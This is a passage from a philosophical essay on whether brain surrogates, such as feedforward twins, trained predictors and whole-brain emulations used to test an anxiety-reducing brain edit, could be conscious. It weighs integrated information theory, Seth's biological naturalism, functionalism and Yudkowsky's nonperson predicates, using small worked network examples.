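Mathematicians have long known that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model could reach the woman's answers in a different way from her brain. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network (one whose signals never loop back) that gives practically the same outputs for the same inputs over a fixed period. This would refute the recurrence requirement in premise 2 if matching a brain's behaviour were enough to predict how an edit would change that behaviour.

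### The unfolding argument

To unfold a recurrent network, a designer copies all its units once for each time step and arranges the copies in layers. Each copy receives signals from the previous layer instead of from units in the same network a moment earlier. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works exactly for networks of noisy on-off units that all update together. If the original network has n units and runs for T steps, the feedforward version needs n(T + 1) units.

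In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this fact to argue against theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts are connected, chiefly integrated information theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Experiments on consciousness depend on what people report, and a feedforward twin would make the same reports as the original. Supporters of such a theory must either accept that the twin is conscious, which makes the theory false, or deny it, which no experiment can support because the twin passes every test that the original passes. Doerig and colleagues exclude tests that look inside the system because, they argue, nobody can assume in advance which brain activity indicates consciousness. Critics dispute this and other premises, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the debate as continuing.

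The objection to premise 2 requires only that the twin exist, which both sides accept. *Consciousness* (2014), which presents integrated information theory, grants that a feedforward network can approximate a recurrent one for a limited number of steps, though it generally needs many more units and connections. Doerig and colleagues count current from an implanted electrode as an input like any other. A twin of the woman's brain would therefore match her responses to stimulation as well as to sights and sounds, so it would have perturbational validity for all the inputs it covers.

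Such a twin would be enormous. If a brain were a network of 86 billion on-off units that updated every millisecond, which is a drastic simplification, its twin would need about five quadrillion units to cover one minute. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull.

But feedback doesn't always save space. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. One has feedback between its memory elements, while the other passes information between them in only one direction. Both circuits need three bits of memory, and they behave identically.

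A twin that copies the brain layer by layer also keeps most of the brain's organisation, including the algorithmic recurrence that Butlin and colleagues count as an indicator of consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues take the stricter view that, under recurrent processing theory, a purely feedforward network would not be conscious, however intelligent it became.

Other features, such as a global workspace, survive unfolding however we interpret them. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of the workspace, in which each layer copies its contents to the next and any other process can read them along the way. They note that their argument therefore leaves workspace theory untouched. But on that theory the twin would be as strong a candidate for consciousness as the brain, which is a concern for the clinic. Unfolding therefore refutes premise 2 only if recurrence means a physical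 loop and integration means φ.

### Four noisy units and a chain

He and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four units are each on or off. At every step, each unit should switch on if an odd number of the other three are on, and off otherwise. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the first unit's state, and the output is its state two steps later.

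Over two steps, the starting states of the other three units cancel out. The output then matches the input whenever an even number of units have made a mistake at the step that counts. The probability of this is

P = ½ [1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)(2p₃ − 1)(2p₄ − 1)]

where p₁ to p₄ are the four reliabilities. The product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155, so P is about 0.578.

The second system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697. The input is the first unit, and the output is the third unit two steps later. They match if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², or again about 0.578. The two systems have the same probabilities from every starting state, so they can't be distinguished by setting the input and reading the output at this delay, however many trials are run. But φ is 0.28 bits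 for the four-unit network and zero for the chain, because nothing feeds into the chain's first unit and cutting the connections into it changes nothing.

The two systems match only at a delay of two steps, and recording a single interior unit can tell them apart, with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. He and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot decide between two mechanisms from behaviour alone, but can if they have access to the inside.

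They also found that φ can change abruptly when a mechanism barely changes. In the same four-unit network, φ is 1.13 bits when all reliabilities are about 0.822. The smallest reduction in one unit's reliability cuts φ to 0.33 bits but hardly changes the output probability. It is hard to see why a predictor of behaviour would need a high φ if φ can fall by 70% with so little effect on behaviour.

### Editing both systems

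He and colleagues did not compare how the pair respond to an edit, so the figures below are a new calculation from their formulas. If an edit lowers the fourth unit's reliability from 0.85 to 0.70, the last factor in the product falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The product then falls to about 0.089, and the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.544.

The chain has no counterpart to the fourth unit, so the edit can't be made in it. It keeps giving 0.578 until somebody resets its links to about 0.649, and they must already know the answer to choose that number.

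| | Four-unit network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches input before the edit | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| Output matches input after the edit | 0.544 | 0.578, or 0.544 with its links reset |
| φ before the edit | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| φ after the edit | 0.18 bits | 0 |

A perfect match in behaviour before the edit therefore did not hold after it. But a formula gave the new value without anyone having to build or run the edited network, and a pocket calculator can evaluate that formula without having the network's loops or its φ. So in this small case, a model can predict an edit to a recurrent, integrated system without being recurrent or integrated in the same way.

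The formula succeeds because it has a separate term for each unit, so it represents the mechanism without having the same kind of mechanism itself. It is short only because the units' errors combine simply. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for a brain, and without one a model has to work through the interactions step by step.

An unfolded twin does better than the chain because it contains copies of the original parts. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) use a system with two variables, x and y, that are each 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the input is always 1, the output repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. Holding y at 0 keeps the output at 0.

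In the unfolded twin, a different unit does the job of y at each step. Holding only the second of these units at 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which is wrong from the fourth output onwards. To reproduce the edit, the experimenter has to hold every copy of y at 0. Kanai and Ma also consider a lookup table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs. No part of the table does the job of y, so the experimenter has nothing to hold at 0.

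### Describing the edit to a predictor

The clinic could avoid altering the model at all by using a predictor that takes descriptions of the edit and of the woman's situation and returns her likely response. An emulation, by contrast, undergoes the edit.

A device that predicts the effects of edits to a brain is possible in principle. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, discusses the universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that takes a description of any other computing machine, along with that machine's input, and produces the same output. If the description is edited, the output changes to match. But a universal machine usually works through the described machine's steps, so using one to predict a brain would amount to emulating it. A model that predicted a brain without working like one would have to skip most of those steps.

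The crudest way to skip them is a table with an entry for every combination of edit and situation. If an edit could set each of 20 connections to one of ten strengths, there would be 10²⁰ possible edits, even before counting situations. A trained neural network avoids this by finding regularities that let it predict many cases from a few examples. Those regularities might be the brain's own. Doerig and colleagues note experimental evidence that a difficult task strongly constrains what a network with a limited number of neurons is like. A compact predictor of the woman's judgement might therefore come to resemble her brain in some respects, but this is only a tendency, and premise 2 requires a necessity.

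The predictor would also need a great deal of data. Mitelut estimates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, from 128 places in the brain at 1,000 samples a second, would yield about 100 trillion data points, roughly the amount of text he estimates went into training GPT-4. This comparison overstates how much the recordings would contain, because samples a thousandth of a second apart are largely repetitive. The recordings would also come from unedited animals in ordinary life, and simulations by García Alanis and colleagues suggested that more data doesn't make up for missing interventions.

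Edits unlike those in the training data are a larger difficulty. The four-unit network shows how a predictor could fail on them. Suppose the predictor's designers have data on any number of edits to one unit at a time. The formula is linear in each reliability when the others are held fixed, so a predictor that adds up the separate effects fits all these data perfectly. Turning either the third or the fourth unit alone into a coin flip lowers the output probability from 0.578 to 0.5.

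For an edit to both units, the additive predictor subtracts 0.078 twice and gives 0.422, so the output would be the opposite of the input more often than not. The true probability is still 0.5. Data on single edits could not have revealed the mistake, because the additive rule and the true one give the same predictions for all single edits. The clinic's edit strengthens inhibition in both the amygdala and the insula, so a prediction of its effects could be wrong for the same reason, even with excellent data on each region separately.

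Good performance on familiar cases would not show which rule a predictor had learned. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

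### Where the training data come from

A predictor can learn only from edits that somebody or something has undergone. No patient has had the anxiety edit, and neither milder interventions nor animals are good substitutes.

Emulations would be the most flexible source of training data. Researchers could make thousands of different edits to detailed emulations, record what happened, and train a smaller predictor on the results. The predictor might be nothing like a moral patient. But if the emulations were conscious, some of the harm would have moved to an earlier stage, where clinic staff wouldn't see it, because the anxious states, deceptions and resets that make testing on emulations objectionable would have happened while the researchers gathered the data.

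Training a predictor on runs of an emulation could still reduce the total number of runs. If 10,000 runs trained a predictor that served a million patients, there would be one run for every hundred patients instead of at least one for each. The reduction depends on how much the patients have in common. It would probably be large for predicting something like how strongly inhibition in the amygdala lowers fear. It would be small for predicting the woman's considered judgement, which depends on her own memories and standards, and the researchers might have to run many edits on an emulation of her.

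Researchers could also take their data from emulations of parts of a brain instead of whole ones. An emulation of an isolated amygdala circuit is much less likely to be conscious than an emulation of a person, and it could supply some of the data the predictor needs. But it could not supply data on how the rest of the brain adjusts to the edit, which is where the feared side effect would arise.

### Mitelut's case against harmless predictors

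All of this assumes that the predictor is not conscious. Mitelut's contrary view rests on his path-independent neural causality conjecture, which holds that experience depends on which neural states occur, not on what causes them.

He defends it with a thought experiment about two neurons. An experimenter records every signal that reaches them, cuts their natural connections, and replays the same signals through electrodes. The neurons fire exactly as before, and Mitelut argues that the difference could not be detected from the system's own activity. He then extends the procedure to larger circuits, including recurrent ones, until artificial signals drive the whole brain. He reasons that if two neural states together are sufficient for an experience, it doesn't matter what caused them.

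Even if this conjecture is right, it covers only neurons that are driven artificially. In one of Mitelut's illustrations, an emulator supplies the signals to a biological network that has lost its internal connections. The conjecture implies that this network could have the original experiences, but not that the emulator could.

He assumes much of the answer in his definition of an ideal emulator. Under one axiom, no empirical test can distinguish the conscious states of an organism from those of its ideal emulator, and he says such an emulator must be conscious "by definition". He presents the axiom as a statement about how researchers measure conscious states. On that reading, it leaves open whether an emulator that passes every test is conscious.

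The theory also places few limits on the data an emulator could be built from. Mitelut sees no barrier in principle to building an accurate one from enough fMRI data, although he doubts that current scans would suffice. But an fMRI signal averages over very large numbers of neurons, so many different neural states would produce the same recording. A model could therefore predict the signal perfectly without determining which of those states the brain was in, and according to the conjecture, experience depends on that state. Mitelut acknowledges that his theory doesn't identify which states are necessary or sufficient for consciousness, and that nobody knows how detailed an emulation would have to be.

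Integrated information theory contradicts the conjecture. It implies that replacing a brain's connections with electrodes would destroy the causal structure that makes the brain conscious, even if every neuron kept firing at the same times. Under theories that define consciousness by function, the answer would depend on whether the predictor reproduced the relevant functions or only their results.

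*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that language models are much closer than human brains to lookup tables with the same behaviour, and that no theory with real content could count such a table as conscious. It proposes tying consciousness to continual learning, which a deployed model with fixed settings lacks. On this view, a predictor that stopped learning after training would not be conscious. But the woman would keep learning after the edit, and a surrogate that had to follow her for months might need to learn too. The argument also depends on its assumption about lookup tables, which some versions of functionalism reject.

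### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the usual method of testing theories of consciousness cannot decide between these views. In a typical experiment, the experimenter uses the theory to predict what a person is experiencing from data from inside the brain, such as a scan, and separately infers the experience from what the person says or does. A mismatch counts against the theory.

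A substitution replaces a system with another that gives the same reports but has different internal workings. The theory's prediction changes but the experimenter's inference doesn't, so the two must differ for at least one of the systems. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary freely while reports stay fixed, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Unfolding is one kind of substitution, and replacing a brain with a suitably programmed general-purpose computer would be another, so they think the problem affects most current theories.

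A theory can avoid this problem by making consciousness depend entirely on what a system can report. But its predictions could then never disagree with the reports, and Kleiner and Hoel show that this would make the theory impossible to test. They also consider relying only on human reports, but object that this would discard evidence from animals and that some changes inside a human brain might leave its reports the same.

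Designers build a brain surrogate to reproduce a person's responses in a different system, so its reports of fear could not settle whether it felt any.

Ganesh defends functionalism against the argument. He argues that a substitution that changes a system's internal workings causes a mismatch only if it also changes what the theory predicts. Some functionalist theories define a mental state by its place in a pattern of inputs, outputs and other states, regardless of how the system encodes it. In the two tollbooth circuits, the state that one stores as 100 and the other as 111 is the same functional state, because it leads to the same next states and outputs. A theory of this kind makes the same prediction for both circuits, so the substitution causes no mismatch. Ganesh proves that this is true of any substitution that leaves all the inputs and outputs the same.

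This defence would create a problem for the clinic, because a functionalist who thinks the woman is conscious must think the same of a feedforward twin that shares all her brain's functional states. Kanai and Ma point out that when only external inputs and outputs count, even a complete lookup table is equivalent to the original. They regard this as a defect, and propose that to count as equivalent, a system must also respond to changes in its internal parts as the original does. By this standard, the unfolded twin differs from the brain because no single part of it corresponds to a neuron that persists over time. They leave open whether that difference matters for consciousness.

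Supporters of integrated information theory can say that the twin is unconscious. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that consciousness would then have no influence on what anyone reports. People's accounts of their own experience would be unreliable, yet the theory starts from such accounts. If they are right, the clinic has least reason to trust the theory under which using a feedforward surrogate is most clearly permissible.

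The functionalist conclusion applies only to a surrogate that matches the woman for every possible input. A model that predicts only one thing, such as how far her fear of faces would fall, doesn't come close, so functionalism gives no reason to treat it as her equivalent. The clinic can therefore lower the moral risk by asking narrower questions. This is hardest when the clinic wants to predict her considered judgement, because nobody can list in advance the arguments and situations she might have to respond to.

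## Whether a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious

To predict the woman's considered judgement, the clinic might need an emulation of her whole brain. Under premise 3, the emulation would have a substantial chance of being conscious because it has integration, recurrence and a self-model. Critics reply that only the simulated brain has these features, since the simulated amygdala and insula send signals back and forth while the computer's processor reads numbers from memory and writes new ones. Whether having these features in simulation is enough depends on what consciousness is.

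### Storms and sums

A weather simulation can accurately predict a storm without making the computer wet. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses this example to argue that simulations generally lack the causal powers of the things they simulate. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 does produce the actual sum, 42. Seth accepts this. In his view, a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing, as it is for a sum. The storm example therefore cannot show whether computation is sufficient for consciousness.

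The woman's anxiety seems to have some effects that a program could reproduce and others that it could only simulate. It draws her attention to threats and makes her avoid risks, and a program could change an emulation's attention and choices in the same way. It also makes her heart race, but a simulated heart pumps no blood. People who disagree about whether emulations would be conscious disagree about whether the feeling of fear is more like the changes in attention and choices or more like the pumping of blood.

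One reply to Seth is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated person can feel, which is the point in dispute. Kanai and Ma claim only that simulated water plays the role of water inside the simulation, where it can make a virtual body float and dissolve virtual salt, even though the computer stays dry. They conclude that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious until we specify which causal relations matter for consciousness.

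### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the relations between physical parts. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and they argue that a simulation of a brain, however detailed, would not have the brain's consciousness. To find out whether the computer is conscious, an assessor would have to calculate φ for its transistors, not for the simulated neurons.

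Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, did this calculation for a system small enough to analyse exactly. The simulated system has four units, each on or off, and the computer that simulates it has 117. Four registers (small memory stores) hold the current state of the simulated units, and others hold a table of the rules those units follow. A selector circuit uses the current state to look up the next one in the table. Buffers keep the result until a clock lets the registers update. The computer takes eight steps to simulate one step of the original, and it reproduces the original's sequence of states indefinitely.

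The four original units form a single complex, the theory's term for a set of parts with its own consciousness. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that it splits into 24 small complexes. In the theory, the amount of consciousness in a complex is Φ, the sum of the contributions of its parts and of the relations between them, and none of the 24 has a Φ above 6. When the researchers replaced the four units with four that follow a different rule, the causal structure of the simulated system changed substantially, but the computer's stayed much the same.

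The difference arises because the units in the original system act on one another directly, whereas in the computer every influence passes through a few shared parts. These bottlenecks divide the machine into nearly separate pieces. Under the theory, an assessor can also treat groups of parts, such as whole logic gates, as single units, but Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to match the original at these coarser scales.

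Findlay and colleagues argue that engineers could enlarge this design until it simulated any system, and the bottlenecks would remain. They base this on the architecture, since exact calculation becomes infeasible for large systems. They state the furthest consequence cautiously, writing that a computer could "possibly" simulate a person's neurons without replicating the person's experience.

If they are right, premise 3 fails for an emulation on a conventional computer, and the trade-off between information and moral risk disappears there. The computer might still have traces of experience, because Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor attached to a one-bit memory could have one. But on this theory the clinic's computer would experience about as much while emulating a terrified woman as while running any other program.

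The trade-off could return on different hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to a silicon brain and concludes that it would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Neuromorphic chips are a step in that direction, because their many units work in parallel and signal to one another somewhat as neurons do. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse a model of such a chip while it simulates another system. They foresee three possible results: almost no causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system, or a rich structure that matches it. The clinic's moral position could therefore depend on which chips it uses.

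Living tissue poses a different problem because the theory attributes consciousness to any tissue that is integrated enough, whether or not researchers can learn anything from it. Tononi and Koch think that even a nearly silent cortex might have experiences, provided its neurons could fire. An organoid might then be a moral patient even though it is useless for predicting the woman's judgement.

### Behaviour without consciousness, and the reverse

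Under integrated information theory, an emulation on a conventional computer could plead with the clinic's staff to stop, and its pleading would be no evidence that it felt anything. The theory could also count a system as conscious when nothing in its behavior suggests it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that the theory seems to make a simple circuit for correcting errors in data, if large enough, far more conscious than a human being. Tononi did not disown this kind of implication, and gave his reply the alternative title "the conscious grid".

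In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reject the theory because it allows such mismatches. They think a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it. Herzog and colleagues made a similar objection about the feedforward twin, because under the theory consciousness doesn't influence what anyone reports.

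Marshall and colleagues answer that behaviour and experience go together in humans for evolutionary reasons, even though engineers can separate them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* adds that the dispute should be decided by how well each theory explains human consciousness, not by how sophisticated machines become.

Human experiments give the theory some support. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is widespread and varied in people who are awake, and becomes local or uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as the theory predicted. But every brain tested was made of neurons. A functionalist could accept all the results and say that integration matters because of the processing it makes possible. The experiments therefore give no reason to favour physical integration over simulated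 integration.

### Biological naturalism

The philosopher John Searle held that conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in the nervous system, a view he called "biological naturalism". In his best-known argument against computer minds, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. To people outside, the replies seem to come from a fluent speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. An emulation also follows rules, so the same reasoning would apply to its apparent fear.

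Kanai and Ma accept the conclusion for a system that only shuffles symbols, but they add that if the whole room had the same internal organisation as a Chinese speaker, a sceptic would have to say what it still lacked.

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for a slightly different claim, that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument for it starts from a theory of perception in which the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they fail. The brain also makes guesses about signals from inside the body, mainly to control things like blood pressure and keep them within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods come from these guesses, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Every cell also helps keep the body alive, including neurons, which constantly rebuild their own parts. Some neurons may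 fire partly to protect themselves from harmful oxygen compounds, so their signalling would be part of how they survive. Seth concludes that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from the living material that does it.

Seth's account is more relevant to the woman's anxiety than theories based on seeing shapes. If anxiety is part of how a brain keeps a vulnerable body alive, an emulation has nothing to protect. The clinic could give it a simulated body with a simulated heartbeat, but on Seth's view that wouldn't give it a living body, just as adding rain to a weather model doesn't make anything wet.

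Seth's second argument is about energy. Conventional computers use energy to keep every 0 and 1 exact, which lets any machine run the same program with the same result. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't compute this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them, and a digital computer could only approximate them.

Seth presents these as reasons for doubt, not as a disproof of machine consciousness, and his critics question how much they establish. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online reply, makes the most general objection, that Seth shows the brain has features that go beyond computation and could be essential for consciousness, but gives little evidence that they are. Kleiner's published commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique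 to living systems. In *Steam-engine naturalism*, Manuel Baltieri and Ryota Kanai reject the inference from Seth's theory of perception to a biological limit on consciousness. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, points out that many proposed links between biology and consciousness would leave conscious AI possible. Ruling it out requires the claim that, at least as a matter of natural law, nothing can be conscious without biological states.

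These objections seem right that the argument has a gap. Brains evolved from living cells, so it is unsurprising that they mix signalling with self-repair, but that mixing doesn't show which of the two produces fear. Still, nobody has found a conscious system that isn't alive, and Seth's account gives a specific reason why mood might depend on life.

If Seth is right, the trade-off applies to living tissue but not to software. The clinic might also lose little accuracy by moving to software. A simulation could represent nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely and carries signals between neurons, as numbers, just as a weather model represents moisture. If Seth is right, a sufficiently detailed simulation could therefore predict the edit's effects without being conscious, which would refute the argument's conclusion. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become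 more brain-like or life-like, so the concern would grow if the clinic used hardware that reproduced more of the brain's physical processes.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

According to computational functionalism, a faithful emulation would be conscious whatever it runs on. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one of the best-known arguments for this. He imagines surgeons replacing the woman's neurons one by one with silicon devices, each of which sends exactly the signals the old neuron would have sent in every situation. Once all her neurons have been replaced, she still behaves just as before. If her fear disappeared when one particular neuron was replaced, her feeling it would have depended on a single cell, which seems unlikely. If it faded gradually, there was a stage at which she felt only slightly afraid but sincerely described terror. Chalmers finds it implausible that her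 feelings could change so much without affecting anything she thinks or does, and infers that she would still be conscious.

Seth reports two criticisms. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on neurons, her experience would change during the operation, but she might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that exact replacements are possible, since neurons affect one another through metabolism, electric fields and precise timing. The second objection matters less for the clinic, because an emulation that behaved differently from the woman for these reasons would not be a good surrogate anyway.

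The argument also does not show that an emulation on a conventional computer would be conscious, even if it shows that a silicon brain would be. After the operation, the silicon brain still has billions of separate devices that signal to one another directly. A supporter of integrated information theory can agree that this brain is conscious, because it keeps the causal structure of the original.

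In a second series of replacements, a central computer would work out the signals for two of the devices, then four, then all of them, and send the results back by radio. Finally, engineers would remove the devices and connect the computer to her nerves. Her muscles would receive the same signals throughout, so she would behave in the same way, but integrated information theory implies that her consciousness would break up somewhere along the way. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Murray Shanahan, uses variations on gradual replacement to criticise the theory's denial of digital consciousness.

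Supporters of the theory already accept abrupt changes. Tononi and Koch predict that if the connections between the two halves of the brain weakened steadily, a minimal further change would suddenly turn one mind into two. But splitting a brain changes what a person can do and report. In the second series of replacements, nothing outside the computer changes, so the woman's consciousness would disappear and no one, including her, could report it.

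Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious", and refer to Chalmers for the supporting argument. They also tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that running it at double speed produces the same amount of experience in half the time. On this view, if the clinic ran 10,000 trials and the surrogate felt ten minutes of fear in each, the total would be about 69 days of fear, even if faster computers finished the trials sooner.

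The trade-off then holds fully for emulations, including those on ordinary computers. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, argues that if functionalism is true and experiences matter morally, tormenting an emulation is wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a human.

Someone can accept functionalism without accepting that software could be conscious, though. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? A Framework for Classifying Objections and Constraints*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to digital consciousness and find that many are compatible with some form of functionalism. For example, someone could believe that consciousness depends on analogue computation, which uses continuously varying quantities. A digital emulation would then only approximate the right computation. Conversely, someone could reject functionalism and still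 think that a digital machine with the right physical design would be conscious.

### Simulating, realising and duplicating

Kanai and Ma call their position intrinsic computational functionalism. On this view, consciousness depends on computation that belongs to a system's own physical workings, not to an observer's interpretation of them. They distinguish several relations between a computer and a brain.

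- A system *simulates* a brain if somebody interprets its states as standing for the brain's states. A printed table of the woman's predicted firing rates could count. If a reader crosses out a number, nothing else on the page changes.
- A system *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, for every relevant input and disturbance. Matching one recorded run is not enough.
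- A system *realises* the computation if, in addition, the states are real divisions within it, which affect what it does next. In a program that keeps the strength of the amygdala's inhibition in one memory location and reads it at every step, changing that value changes everything that follows.
- A system *duplicates* a brain if it also reproduces the brain's physical make-up, as an exact copy in living neurons would.

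Kanai and Ma hold that realisation is what matters for consciousness. A movie of a brain doesn't realise the brain's organisation, since altering one frame doesn't alter the next. A duplicate does, but they consider duplication more than is necessary. They prove that if consciousness depends only on the organisation a system realises, an emulation that realises the same organisation as a conscious brain has the same consciousness. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, and that the main difficulty is saying what counts as the same organisation.

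This view connects premise 1 to premise 3 more closely than the others do, because premise 1 and Kanai and Ma's criterion for realisation both concern how a system responds to changes in its own workings. The clinic needs the right response to only one edit, whereas realisation requires it for every relevant intervention, so meeting the clinic's need does not guarantee realisation. But each change that makes an emulation more reliable for untested edits also brings it closer to meeting the criterion. A predictor that only receives a description of the edit avoids this, because it needs no internal part that corresponds to the amygdala.

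Kanai and Ma leave open whether a conventional computer can realise a brain's organisation, because one machine can be divided up at several scales, from transistors to simulated neurons. Among these overlapping candidates, integrated information theory counts only the one with the most φ as conscious. If a group of transistors scored 5 and the emulated brain running on it scored 4, the emulated brain would have no consciousness of its own. Kanai and Ma don't adopt this rule and allow that both might be conscious. They also object that treating transistors as the basic units is a choice made by an outside observer. But they offer no alternative rule for choosing the scale, and their mathematics so far covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states, which doesn't include brains.

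Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must identify what it lacks. Integrated information theorists answer that it lacks direct physical connections between the units, and Seth answers that it lacks the processes that keep cells alive. The two sides therefore disagree about which structure matters, and asking the emulation cannot settle the question, since both expect a faithful emulation to report the same feelings as the woman.

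### Verdicts on four kinds of surrogate

The four views differ over which surrogates could be conscious.

| View | Living tissue | Emulation on a conventional computer | Emulation on brain-like hardware | Feedforward predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Yes, if integrated enough | No, apart from traces that any computer has | Possibly, if its physical connections resemble a brain's | No |
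| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Possibly, since life is necessary but may not be enough | No | Unlikely, but more plausible as the hardware becomes more life-like | No |
| Computational functionalism | Yes, if it carries out the right computations | Yes, if faithful enough | Yes, if faithful enough | Only if it reproduces the right computations |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Yes, if it realises the right organisation | Open, depending on which scale counts | Open, for the same reason | Not if consciousness needs parts that persist and feed back |

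For the anxiety edit, an emulation on brain-like hardware is the hardest to defend, because none of the four views completely rules out that it would be conscious. The clinic could more easily defend running the same emulation on a conventional computer, and the predictions would be just as good if it ran equally accurately. This advantage depends on integrated information theory or biological naturalism being true. If functionalism is true, moving the emulation to a conventional computer would make no difference to whether it is conscious.

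## What it takes to be clearly not a moral patient

The clinic has to decide whether to run a surrogate before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right. According to Premise 4, a system with a substantial chance of being conscious is not clearly a non-patient. This is hard to deny for anyone who thinks consciousness is enough for some moral status, because a system that may be conscious may then also have moral status. The difficulty is what "clearly" means. If it means "certainly", no surrogate passes, and even a thermostat would fail. If it means only that moral status is very unlikely, some useful surrogates might pass, which would make the argument's conclusion false.

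### A test that must never clear a person

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that if an advanced AI tried to predict the people around it, its most accurate models of them might themselves be people. He drew an analogy with astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that looked little like the solar system. Modeling simplified planets moment by moment under gravity gave much better predictions, accurate enough to reveal Neptune through its effect on the orbit of Uranus. Yudkowsky expects accurate predictions about people to come in the same way. People say that they have experiences, and the model that best predicts this remark may produce it for much the same reason they do.

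The analogy gives a reason to expect accurate models to resemble their subjects in detail, but not to think that they share their subjects' experiences. Theories of consciousness disagree on that question. Accurate models also tend to resemble their subjects but don't have to. For example, a short formula predicted the edit to the four-unit network. Yudkowsky calls the outcome likely, not certain.

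Calling part of a model abstract, such as a single number for "level of fear", doesn't show that the model isn't conscious. As Yudkowsky argues, that part is still a working part of the program, and the parts together may still be sentient. The relevant question is how much structure the abstraction removed, and replacing hundreds of millions of neurons with one number removes a great deal.

His proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that sorts programs into two groups. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, labels these groups "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person. Its designers therefore need only to recognise some things that lack consciousness, which doesn't require a full theory of it.

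Designers could also use several predicates and clear a model that satisfies any one of them, since one correct clearance is enough. But a fault in any of the predicates could then clear a person by mistake. If ten predicates each had an independent 1% chance of containing such a fault, the chance that at least one was faulty would be nearly 10%.

A test that clears only rocks, to use Arbital's example, is safe but not useful. To be useful to the clinic, a test must clear at least one model that can answer the clinic's question. A test that cleared only the one-variable equation with two resting states would be safe, but that equation can't answer the question because it contains nothing about the woman's judgement.

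Arbital also predicts that, for any test, the search for accurate models of people will tend to turn up models that the test gets wrong. Suppose the clinic's test clears every program without loops, and its engineers search for the most accurate program that passes. They could end up with the unfolded twin of the woman's brain, which passes although some functionalist views imply that it is as conscious as she is.

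Yudkowsky said he had no predicate of this kind beyond trivial ones. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't check whether a test ever clears a conscious program without some programs they know to be conscious. The bioethicist Alex McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers a similar plan for organoids. Researchers would deliberately create consciousness once, learn what produces it, and keep later organoids below that point. This would limit the total harm but require causing some of it on purpose.

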